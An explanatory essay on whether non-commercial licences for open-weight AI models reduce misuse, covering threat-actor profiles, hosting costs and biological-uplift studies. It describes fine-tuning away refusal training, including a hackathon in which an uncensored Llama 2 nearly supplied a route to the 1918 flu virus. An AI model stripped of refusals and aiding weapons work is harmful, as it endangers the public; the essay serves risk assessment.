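# Non-commercial licences for frontier AI model weights, and the limits of open release for dangerous capabilities

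## What open weights and non-commercial licences are, and why they were linked to misuse

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does, for anyone to download. The download usually comes with a licence, and some licences forbid commercial use. Meta, which owns Facebook, justified two such licences in 2022 and 2023 as a way to prevent misuse. The models they covered were weak by 2026 standards. As the most capable ("frontier") models have improved, concern has shifted toward cyberattacks and biological weapons. Some developers and researchers now think the weights of certain models should not be published under any licence.

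### Weights, services and downloads

A language model computes its answer from the words of a question and a very large set of stored numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, which means adjusting them over a great many examples until the outputs improve. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which studied open weights under a 2023 presidential order, notes that a model's architecture and training data also affect its performance. But a person who has the weights and the code to run them has a working model.

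Most people use a model without having its weights. They type into a website or use software that sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the model runs on the company's computers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that a developer offering a model this way can tighten the safety filters, watch for suspicious patterns of use, cut off a customer or shut the system down.

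Downloading the weights ends that arrangement. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own or rented machines, and the developer cannot see how they use it. This privacy has legitimate uses. For example, the NTIA notes that health care and finance firms may want to use a model without passing confidential data to its developer. But the same privacy also protects people who intend to misuse the model.

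Holders of the weights can also change the model. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of data, such as text in a language that the original training covered poorly. Fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than building a model from scratch. Users can also compress a model or merge several models without any new data.

Developers use refusal training to teach a finished model to decline dangerous requests. This changes the model's behaviour but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so a user with the weights can fine-tune the model to remove the refusals and share the altered copy. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a policy statement from Thinking Machines, a company that publishes its own open-weight models, concludes that refusals are not a durable safeguard for an open release. Closed models have similar weaknesses.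 Users get past refusals with cleverly worded prompts, and some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, which customers can use to remove refusals. However, the company running a closed model still has a chance to notice and respond.

A developer cannot take back model weights once someone has downloaded them. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) state in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that open release is irreversible. A developer can ask Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, to remove a file, but anyone who already has a copy can share it by other means. The French company Mistral AI bypassed Hugging Face when it released the weights of Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers of open models also cannot detect patterns of abuse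 or trace a particular misuse to its source, which makes harm harder to prevent and remedy.

The size of the largest models limits misuse somewhat. Running and fine-tuning them takes expensive hardware and expertise, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* attributes the misuse risk from frontier open-weight models mainly to well-resourced actors. Large models are also more likely to run in commercial data centres, where a legal demand to take them down has a better chance of working than one against a file on someone's laptop.

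### The families of licence

People often call open-weight models "open source", but the terms differ. Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds such models, reserves "open source" in the lecture *Open Language Models* for releases that include the training data and code along with the weights, so that others can study and reproduce the work. The OLMo models from the research institute Ai2 meet that standard, while DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models are only open-weight. There is also a legal difference. The Open Source Definition, which dates from 1998, does not allow a licence to discriminate against people or fields of use. A ban on commercial use discriminates against a field of use, so a model under a non-commercial licence is not open source even if its developer publishes everything else.

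Model licences fall into four broad families:

- A permissive licence allows nearly any use, including sale, provided that the user keeps the copyright notice. DeepSeek released its R1 model under one of these, the MIT licence.
- A non-commercial licence allows research or personal use and forbids commercial use without separate permission. Nvidia's NV-Embed-v2, a model for text search, carries a standard licence of this type from Creative Commons.
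- A revenue gate requires a separate agreement from firms above a stated revenue. The licence for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, sets a threshold of $20 million for hosting providers, companies that run a model on their own computers and sell access to it.
- A use restriction forbids named purposes. OpenRAIL, a licence that researchers designed specifically for AI models, works this way.

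The families can overlap. The licence for MiniMax M3, another Chinese model, has both a revenue gate and a list of forbidden uses. But a non-commercial licence need not list any forbidden uses. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that developers often distribute non-commercial models under licences that list none, such as the Creative Commons non-commercial licence. A hobbyist who used such a model for something dangerous might break criminal law, but would not necessarily break the ban on commercial use.

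Developers have also moved between licence families. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) reports that the image generator Stable Diffusion went from a use-restricted licence to an open-source one and back. DeepSeek placed use restrictions on its V3 model, then released R1 under the MIT licence. *Beyond Release* (2025) records that Alibaba gave its small Qwen2 models permissive licences and its large ones tighter licences.

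Developers may choose a non-commercial licence for reasons unrelated to safety. *The Commercial Tax* (2026) traces the restriction on Nvidia's NV-Embed-v2 to its training data, which included MS MARCO, a Microsoft data set offered only for non-commercial research. An Nvidia representative said publicly that the company could not release the model for commercial use because of such data. Nvidia directs business customers to a separate paid product. A non-commercial licence is therefore not enough evidence that the restriction protects the public.

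### Meta's argument for a non-commercial licence

Meta made that claim in May 2022, when it released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights. Meta wanted to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 and let outside researchers examine a system of that size directly. Its paper *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) says the company chose a noncommercial licence "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse" and to keep the focus on research. Nine months later, Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) used the same phrase about the company's next major language model. Meta would grant access to LLaMA case by case to academics, people affiliated with government and civil society organisations, and industry research laboratories.

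Neither announcement explains how a ban on commercial use would prevent misuse. *OPT* (2022), the research paper on the earlier model, comes closer, but it mostly describes flaws in the model rather than misuse. It calls the model "premature for commercial deployment" because it repeated itself, made factual errors and readily produced toxic language, even from fairly harmless prompts. On one dialogue safety test, in the setting meant to draw out unsafe replies, the model scored 0.567, where lower is better, against 0.250 for BlenderBot 1, an older chatbot fine-tuned on curated conversations. The team had deliberately left out the available remedies because it wanted a faithful replica of GPT-3. It limited the model to non-commercial research in the hope that people would measure these flaws before anyone built products on it.

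This is a reasonable argument about products, because a company that obeys the licence will not give its customers a model that produces offensive language. It is much less clear how a licence would stop a person who wants to do harm. The two announcements list bias, toxicity and false information as dangers, and neither mentions biological weapons.

The legal text went somewhat further than the announcements. Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022) permitted only non-commercial research and added use restrictions, which prohibited military and nuclear purposes, surveillance, biometric processing and anything illegal. Biological weapons were again not among the named purposes. Meta could end the agreement at any time by giving notice, and any breach ended it automatically. In either case, the user would lose legal permission to use the model but would still have the file on their computer.

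A licence sets legal conditions on people who have the weights, while a gated download controls who gets them. Meta used both for OPT-175B. In July 2022, Meta (2022) reported that it had received more than 4,500 requests for access and granted 668, including requests from about 300 universities and 80 industrial laboratories. That is about one in seven, but Meta was still widening access, so the other requests had not necessarily been refused. Staff checked each request by hand before sending a download link, and gave priority to applicants with prior publications, an institutional email address and a detailed research plan.

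The smaller OPT models came under the same licence, but anyone could download them without applying. If the arrangement for OPT-175B did prevent some misuse, the screening of applicants may have helped more than the ban on commercial use. We cannot tell from the OPT-175B and LLaMA releases, because Meta applied both measures to each model and published no comparison. Screening also failed to contain LLaMA, whose weights leaked online within weeks of the announcement.

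### What developers have proposed since

No other major developer appears to have presented a ban on commercial use as its safeguard against misuse, and Meta's later Llama licences allow commercial use subject to an acceptable use policy. A few cases are similar. The developer of MPT-30B, a 2023 model, offered it "as is" and said that it was not meant for commercial use without further safety work, which is close to the reasoning in the OPT paper. The licence for GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August 2026, requires a security review, but only from companies above $10 billion, according to Lambert. *Beyond Release* discusses custom licences that favour researchers over businesses. It says that research access improves scientific integrity, but warns that such licences are hard to understand and enforce.

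Meanwhile the feared misuse has become more serious. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Safeguards that run on a company's servers do not protect copies of a model that people download and run themselves. Open models are also close to closed ones in capability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that when OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risk, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model.

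Developers who take this seriously have mostly turned to other tools. Thinking Machines proposes staged release, in which a developer starts with monitored access for a limited group and widens it only as the evidence allows, with published weights as a possible last step. In December 2026, DeepSeek adopted a policy that sorts models into three tiers by comparing them with existing ones, separately for each area of risk, including chemical and biological. The company may publish the weights of a top-tier model only with documented evidence of a sufficient margin of safety, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also recommends tiers, and says developers should withhold any model they cannot release safely. In all three, the decision depends on what the model can do and who can access it, and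 hardly at all on whether the user makes money.

Withholding weights has drawbacks, and its opponents have a serious case. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* explains the appeal of open weights as ownership, because only a downloaded model truly belongs to its user, free of a company's changing rules. Supporters add that bad actors will obtain capable models regardless, and that defenders need them too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which keeps its own models closed, accepts part of this. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also opposed a proposed US ban on businesses using Chinese open models, arguing that bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. Davison (2026) reprints that passage in *Anthropic lays out its position on Open Weights*.

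Amodei was writing about a government ban, but the objection applies about as strongly to a licence that mainly affects businesses. A developer considering such a licence therefore needs to ask whether a ban on commercial use reduces misuse, and if so, whose misuse. The developer also needs to decide how capable a model must be before publishing its weights is unacceptable under any licence.

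## Working out who might misuse the model and whom a licence would stop

A ban on commercial use can hinder misusers directly, by forbidding what they do, or indirectly, by closing a business they rely on. The direct effect is limited to people who use the model commercially and obey licences. But if a company that sells access to the model withdraws it, all of its customers lose that access, including any dangerous ones who have never read the licence. Most of the case for the ban depends on this indirect effect, so a developer needs to know which misusers rely on such companies.

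Developers have often been vague about who might misuse their models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, by James Zhang of Tsinghua University, collects the descriptions of attackers in the safety policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026. The company Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Other policies refer only to "terrorists" or "well-resourced" actors. Major developers of open models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had mostly published no descriptions, although they have the least control over their models after release.

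Zhang proposes grading an attacker on six attributes: skill with AI systems, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Skill with AI matters most in working out whom a licence would stop. A person at the lowest level, "Basic", can only type prompts into a service run by a hosting provider or the developer. An "Intermediate" user can run a model on machines they control, so they don't need such a service, and an "Expert" can also alter the weights.

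### Five kinds of misuser

The ban on commercial use does not forbid a lone novice from using the model for help with a weapon, because that use is not commercial. Criminal law probably forbids it, and a use restriction in the same licence might too. But novices are the people most likely to be at the Basic level, so many of them will have no easy way to use the model if nobody sells access to it.

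It is harder to tell whether skilled individuals and small groups would need a host. Zhang's worked example for biological and similar weapons is a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone, with training in microbiology, use of a shared university laboratory, several months available and less than $1,000. The researcher's activity is again non-commercial. The profile is inconsistent because it assigns the researcher to the Intermediate level, at which a user would not need a host, but the accompanying text describes someone with little experience beyond consumer chat services, who would need one. A group of several people is more likely to include at least one who can run a model.

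Criminal businesses use models commercially, so the ban formally applies to them. Zhang's example is a group of five who carry out cyberattacks for profit, with a budget between $50,000 and $1 million and enough skill to build their own software around a model. Breaching a licence is trivial compared with the offences such a group already commits. The developer would also have to identify the members before it could sue them, and they are already hiding from the police.

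A public licence is not a serious obstacle to a state weapons programme, which is mostly not commercial and does not need an outside host for the model. The taxonomy's highest levels of equipment and funding include very large computing facilities, high-containment laboratories and budgets above $10 million. A state with those resources can run any published model and employ people to alter it.

The ban on commercial use has most force against a careless but lawful firm, because the firm's use is plainly commercial and it has money and a reputation to lose. Such a firm intends no harm, but it can give access to someone who does. For example, a start-up might build a study aid for biology students, weaken the model's refusals because customers complained about them, and not monitor what people ask. A licence that kept the start-up from using the model would give a novice one fewer way to reach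 it.

So the ban forbids what two of these five groups do, and only the lawful firms have much reason to obey it. It can affect novices and small groups only through the companies that serve them.

### Fewer hosting providers

The most important of these companies are hosting providers. If they stop offering a model, its users must run it themselves, which is a substantial task for the largest models. For example, Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes.

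To run at a useful speed, the whole model has to fit in the fast memory of specialised chips. K3 consists largely of 896 sub-networks called experts. It uses only 16 of them, plus some shared parts, for each piece of text, but the choice changes from one piece to the next, so all 896 must be in memory. According to *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from the chip-rental company Spheron, a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips holds the model with about 743 gigabytes to spare, while eight B200 chips, which have less memory, fall about 25 gigabytes short. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, free software for running models, similarly reports that the model barely fits on one eight-chip B300 server and needs at least sixteen B200s.

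Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for a service with many simultaneous users. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) priced 64 B200s at 25.6 million yuan, or about $3.6 million, in *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (2026). That figure overstates the barrier to misuse, because one misuser needs only enough chips to hold the model.

Most individuals could not afford to buy even that much hardware. The retailer Scan's page *PNY NVIDIA DGX 8x B300 2,100GB AI Server System* lists an eight-chip server for pre-order at about £540,000. Servermall's *NVIDIA DGX B300* page lists a machine in stock at about €1.16 million before tax.

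But a misuser can rent chips instead of buying them. On 12 November 2026 Spheron offered eight B300s for $53.92 an hour, though it could take the machine back without notice. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the market rate at $10.85 per chip per hour on 28 November, or about $87 an hour for eight. DigitalOcean, another cloud company, quotes about $38 an hour, or $27,800 a month, for eight comparable AMD chips on a reserved machine.

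These rates are low compared with what attackers have spent in the past. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. At $87 an hour, $50,000 would rent an eight-chip server for about 24 days, and the graduate researcher's $1,000 would rent one for about eleven hours. Setting up the model would take some of that time, but Spheron estimates only about 50 minutes for a more complicated arrangement of four servers, most of it for the download.

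The remaining obstacle is mostly the skill needed to rent the right machine, install the software and get a very large model to start. Published guides explain these steps, and AI coding assistants can help with them. Hosted access requires none of this skill. On the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison found seven providers already selling K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Most charged $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $15 per million of output, so an answer as long as a novel would cost a couple of dollars.

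K3's licence restricts only hosts above a revenue threshold, which did not keep the model off the market. A non-commercial licence would have required all seven providers, whatever their size, to get permission, which a developer that wanted fewer hosts could have refused.

But even a non-commercial licence would probably not restrict machine rental. A cloud company that rents out a bare server does not run the model itself, and it may not know which model the customer has installed. In its instructions for running K3 on rented machines, Google Cloud tells customers to review the licence and make sure they comply with it, so a customer who intends to misuse the model is responsible for checking their own compliance.

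The hosting argument also weakens for smaller models. ModemGuides (2026) reports that the smallest published copy of Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights, takes up 340 gigabytes after compression and needs a little over 350 gigabytes of memory, part of which can be ordinary computer memory. A workstation with that much memory is expensive, but a person can keep one at home. Smaller models run on ordinary computers, so a shortage of hosts hardly matters for them.

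### Products, takedowns and research

A ban on commercial use could also reduce the number of products and modified versions. Companies do much of the work that makes a published model easy to use, and they often give the results away. When K3 came out, the vLLM team and the company Inferact released a small companion model that drafts text for K3 to check, which raised K3's speed for a single user from 118 tokens a second to 370. Companies would have less reason to do such work on a model they could not sell, so everyone who runs the model, including people who misuse it, would have worse tools.

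This effect is probably modest, because hobbyists and academics also compress and fine-tune models, which a non-commercial licence allows. Only one person needs to make a copy with the refusals removed, and that person may not want money for it.

The licence also gives the developer legal grounds for takedowns. Without it, a developer that objects to a hosted copy may have to show that someone is using the copy for harm, which is difficult from outside. Under a non-commercial licence, the developer only has to show that the host charges money and has no permission. This makes it easier to act against a paid service that sells a version with the refusals removed. It doesn't help against free copies, and developers may not enforce the licence.

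Finally, a non-commercial licence keeps the model available for research. A university group can download the weights, study how the model works internally and test safeguards on it. This does not prevent misuse by itself, but it is the main reason to prefer the licence to withholding the weights. However, anyone else can download the weights too, because nobody checks whether a person downloading a public file is really a researcher.

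### The objection that the ban misses bad actors

The main objection is that bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. Amodei raised this objection against a US ban on businesses using Chinese open models. In his July 2026 statement, published by Anthropic, he wrote that such a ban "does nothing to address" the risk of cyberattacks and biological attacks.

Amodei did not mention non-commercial licences, but the same argument seems to apply to them when people run the model themselves. The licence burdens firms that were unlikely to attack anyone, while novices, small groups and states can still use the same weights. A licence is also weaker in one respect than the ban Amodei rejected, because a government can investigate and punish violations, whereas a developer has to find them and sue.

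The argument is less convincing for businesses that host the model. A legitimate business may be very unlikely to build a weapon but still have a customer who wants to. If the business stops selling access, that customer loses one way to use the model. Amodei's statement does not discuss this possibility, which is the best reply a defender of the licence has.

However, the reply depends on where the customer goes next. When a licence stops lawful hosts from offering the model, only hosts that ignore licences remain, and they are probably less likely to watch their customers for signs of misuse. A novice whom a careful host would have noticed might then go unnoticed, in which case the licence would have made matters worse even if it reduced the total number of users. How much worse depends on how closely the lawful hosts were monitoring their customers, since no monitoring is lost if they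 did none.

The licence also restricts people who were never a threat. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, quotes an open letter that Nvidia organised in July 2026 against restrictions on open weights. Its signatories argue that open models let firms control their own data, adapt a model to their needs and avoid dependence on a single supplier. The letter had 133 signatories by 28 July, up from 25 four days earlier (张, 2026, *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*). Many of them have a commercial interest in open models, since they sell the chips and cloud services that run them. But the benefits they describe are real, and a non-commercial licence removes most of those benefits for business users.

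Some of those businesses are defenders, such as security companies that look for flaws in software, and vaccine makers and DNA-screening firms that help protect against biological attack. Most are commercial, so they would need permission to use the model, while an attacker would simply download it. The open letter claims that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei doubts this, particularly for biology, but his doubt is a reason to restrict access for everyone, not to adopt a licence that restricts defenders and leaves attackers' access mostly intact.

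### A worked example

A simple formula shows how these considerations combine. It covers only the hosting route, which is the most promising one:

misuse prevented = h × c × (1 − s)

Here h is the share of misuse attempts that need a hosting provider, c is the share of providers that comply with the licence, and s is the share of displaced users who find another route. The result is the fraction of all attempts that the licence prevents.

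To illustrate with invented values, suppose that 80% of attempts need a host (h = 0.8) and 90% of hosts comply (c = 0.9). The licence then initially displaces 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of attempts. If nine in ten of the displaced users find another route (s = 0.9), the licence prevents 0.72 × 0.1, or about 7% of attempts. If only three in ten do (s = 0.3), it prevents 0.72 × 0.7, or about 50%, which is seven times as many with the same model, licence and compliance.

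The formula treats c and s as independent, but they are connected. If one host in ten ignores the licence, customers of the other nine can move to it, so a single well-known holdout could push s close to 1. High compliance would therefore prevent much less misuse than complete compliance. The formula also counts all attempts equally, although a skilled group is more likely to succeed than a novice and less likely to need a host. If h is 0.2 for skilled groups, again an invented number, the licence would prevent only about 13% of their attempts, even with s at 0.3. If these groups account for most of the expected harm, the 50% figure is far too high.

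In late 2026, s is probably high for most models that a developer might release. The alternatives include rented machines and hosts that break the licence, but the easiest is to use a different model. DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, is available under the MIT licence, so any company may lawfully host it. A user who finds one model missing from a marketplace can select another from the same list, and the missing model's licence cannot prevent this.

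The substitutes are also good, and they improve quickly. In July, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* acknowledged that the newly announced K3 trailed the best closed models. K3.1 Pro followed three months later, and Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its general index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in November that Moonshot had published the weights. If a developer's new model is no better than K3.1 Pro at a harmful task, keeping hosts from offering it will prevent very little misuse of that kind.

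The value of s is low only if the model is clearly better at the harmful task than anything already available. A non-commercial licence would then do the most good, at least until someone released an equally capable model. But each downloaded copy is also most dangerous in this situation, and the licence does not limit downloads. A developer cannot tell from general scores like those above whether it is in this situation, because two models with the same score may differ greatly in how much they help with biological weapons.

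## Measuring how much a model helps with biological weapons

A developer has to measure uplift to find out whether its model helps people with a harmful task more than the alternatives, such as a search engine or a textbook. Uplift is how much better a person performs the task with the model than with that other help. Uplift depends on the person as well as the model, because advice that a trained virologist could act on may be useless to a novice.

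### Knowledge, planning, skill and materials

A person who wants to make a biological weapon has to learn what to make and how, turn that into a workable plan, carry out the plan in a laboratory, and obtain the materials and equipment. A language model can help most easily with the knowledge and the planning. It can advise on laboratory work but can't do it, and it has little influence over whether a supplier agrees to sell something. The danger therefore depends on which stage stops most people now. A knowledgeable model removes the main obstacle if people mainly lack knowledge, but may remove only a small part of the difficulty if they mainly lack laboratory skill.

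Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that it is hard to write down and usually learned through practice. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that some researchers are wrong to find this reassuring, because the term covers skills of very different difficulty. All three work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that writes many of the tests developers use. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a written procedure reliably in weeks to months. Diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience, but they say the simplest route to harm does not require that skill.

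As evidence that many people can acquire the skills, they note that US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that even high-school students learn laboratory work quickly. However, most of those people had teachers, which someone working in secret would lack. The main dispute is over whether a model can take the teacher's place.

### The 2023 hackathon

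Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to study this for open weights in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. They recruited 17 people, from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, for a hackathon at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The participants pretended to be terrorists and tried to learn how to obtain the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. The researchers chose that virus partly because people now have immunity from its modern descendants, so it would probably not spread.

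Each participant questioned two versions of Llama 2, then the largest model with public weights. One was Meta's ordinary chat version. The other, nicknamed "Spicy", was a copy that other developers had fine-tuned to undo its safety training. Participants were told to state their bad intentions openly, so that the ordinary version would refuse about as reliably as a well-protected future model.

The ordinary version refused almost every openly malicious request, while the altered version almost always tried to help. No participant gathered everything needed in one to three hours, though one came very close. The researchers, who already knew what to look for, could get a complete answer from the altered version in under an hour. Removing the safeguards had cost about $200, while renting the computing power to train the model would have cost an estimated $3 million to $6 million. Gopal and colleagues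 concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire such weapons, however good the safeguards were at release.

*Propaganda or Science*, a 2023 essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, objected that the experiment had no comparison group attempting the same task with only a search engine. The researchers had drawn up their checklist of necessary information from published sources, so the information was available elsewhere, and the experiment could not show whether the model made it easier to find. The essay also asked for evidence that missing information is what stops people from making these weapons. If nearly all of the difficulty lies in the practical work, even a perfect source of information adds little risk.

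One of the paper's authors replied in the comments, conceding that a search-engine group would have made the study substantially more rigorous and saying that the team had considered one and decided against it. The author also agreed that the paper did not show that the open models of 2023 significantly increased the risk from non-experts. But the author stood by the claim about future models, arguing that a good model is more like a cheap expert tutor than a store of public facts. The author asked whether the sceptics would also bet that language models would have almost no effect on ordinary biology research over the next three to ten years. 1a3orn answered that most of the laboratory questions a tutor would help with sound innocent, so a closed model would answer them too.

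*Public Weights?* (2023), a personal blog post by a colleague of the authors at SecureBio, makes the related criticism that the paper lacks a settled message. The hackathon is good evidence that refusals do not survive the release of weights, but it is no evidence about uplift, which is a difference between people who have the model and people who don't. The claim about future models was a forecast that the hackathon could not test.

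The co-author hoped that more rigorous studies, including work at the research institute RAND, would clarify the risk. In RAND's experiment (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 15 teams planned attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the human trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, reports that the difference between the two groups was not significant (p = 0.64). The models of that period were much weaker than those of 2026.

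### Written tests and current open models

Written tests are the easiest evidence to collect, because they need no participants once experts have written the questions. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a multiple-choice test covering biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It excludes anything too sensitive to publish and covers the surrounding knowledge instead. Each chemistry question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. A high score shows that a model has this background knowledge, but not that it can apply it to a real problem or explain it to a beginner. A low score is probably more informative, since a model without this knowledge would be a poor tutor.

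The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes closer to testing what a person in a laboratory needs to know. Virologists wrote its 279 questions about laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities in early 2025. The experts could look things up but could not consult colleagues or language models.

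A VCT question lists four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. This makes moderate differences in knowledge look large. Suppose a question has six statements. A person who judges each statement correctly 77% of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole question right about 21% of the time (0.77⁶). A person who judges each one correctly 90% of the time would get it right about 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

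Those two results are close to the actual scores of experts and current open models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with twelve other open models, including Kimi K3 and two recent versions of the Chinese model GLM. The table shows some of its results. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider potential weapons, and World-Class Biology requires written answers to advanced research problems.

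| Test (percentage correct) | Human experts, approximately | GLM | Kimi K3 | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, questions without images | 21.1 | 56.4 (GLM-5.2) | 50.5 | 52.0 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31 | 60.7 (GLM-5.2) | 60.0 | 61.0 |
| World-Class Biology | 14 | 37.5 (GLM-5.3) | 47.9 | 37.9 |
| WMDP, chemical part | none given | 78.2 (GLM-5.3) | 77.0 | 62.4 |

The expert figures are rough. On the pathogen test, for example, each expert answered only questions that matched their field. But the gap between the models and the experts is wide, and all thirteen models scored above the expert figure on that test, with the top five within one percentage point of each other. A developer whose model does equally well can see that it resembles the others. This helps in judging marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what is already available, but the score does not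 measure how dangerous the whole group is.

These results describe the models as released, and further training might raise them. Reflection AI also gave the models a set of high-risk biological requests that they should refuse. Beam refused 64.6% of them, while ten of the other twelve models refused 35.9% or fewer. For open-weight models, refusal matters less than ability because users can remove it.

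Models do worse when they have to produce a complete piece of work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests them on molecular cloning, the routine laboratory process of joining pieces of DNA and copying the result. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall. It passed 27.0% of its attempts at writing full laboratory procedures, and it failed all ten attempts at 14 of the 50 tasks. Most failures were near misses, in which the model omitted checks that an experienced biologist makes routinely. Failures rarely came from missing basic knowledge. Small error rates compound in long procedures. A plan that depends on ten independent decisions, each with a 90% chance of being right, is entirely right only about 35% of the time.

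### Trials with novices

None of these tests involves a person using the model. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied 57 biology novices working on eight sets of computer-based problems, including the VCT. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with models and with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and they typically did one long task under one of the two conditions. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

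Access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%. On three of the four tests that had expert scores, novices with models did better than experts with only the internet. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could provide. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

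*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that provides the most important evidence on physical laboratory work. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. From June to August 2025 they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

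Participants received goals but no instructions. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measuring genetic material. The trial's main measure was how many people completed the middle three, which together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

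Four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio between these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

Other measures in the trial tended to favour the model group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After the planned analysis, the team added a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that access to AI models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as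 likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive.

The trial was too small for the success rates that occurred. The team had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence against a moderate effect, though it makes a very large effect unlikely for the models of mid-2025.

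Smaller laboratory studies have not settled whether AI provides uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists an Anthropic study of eight people that found no evidence of uplift, and a 2025 pilot with five people in each group whose results tended to favour the AI group but which was too small to be conclusive.

Reflection AI's more recent trial tested how well people could plan using 2026 models. Twenty people with no scientific education and at most undergraduate-level schooling had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert marked the plans against a list of 14 weighted requirements. Nine of the Beam group and eight of the K3 group scored zero. The K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one person's score of 56 made up about 85% of the K3 group's total.

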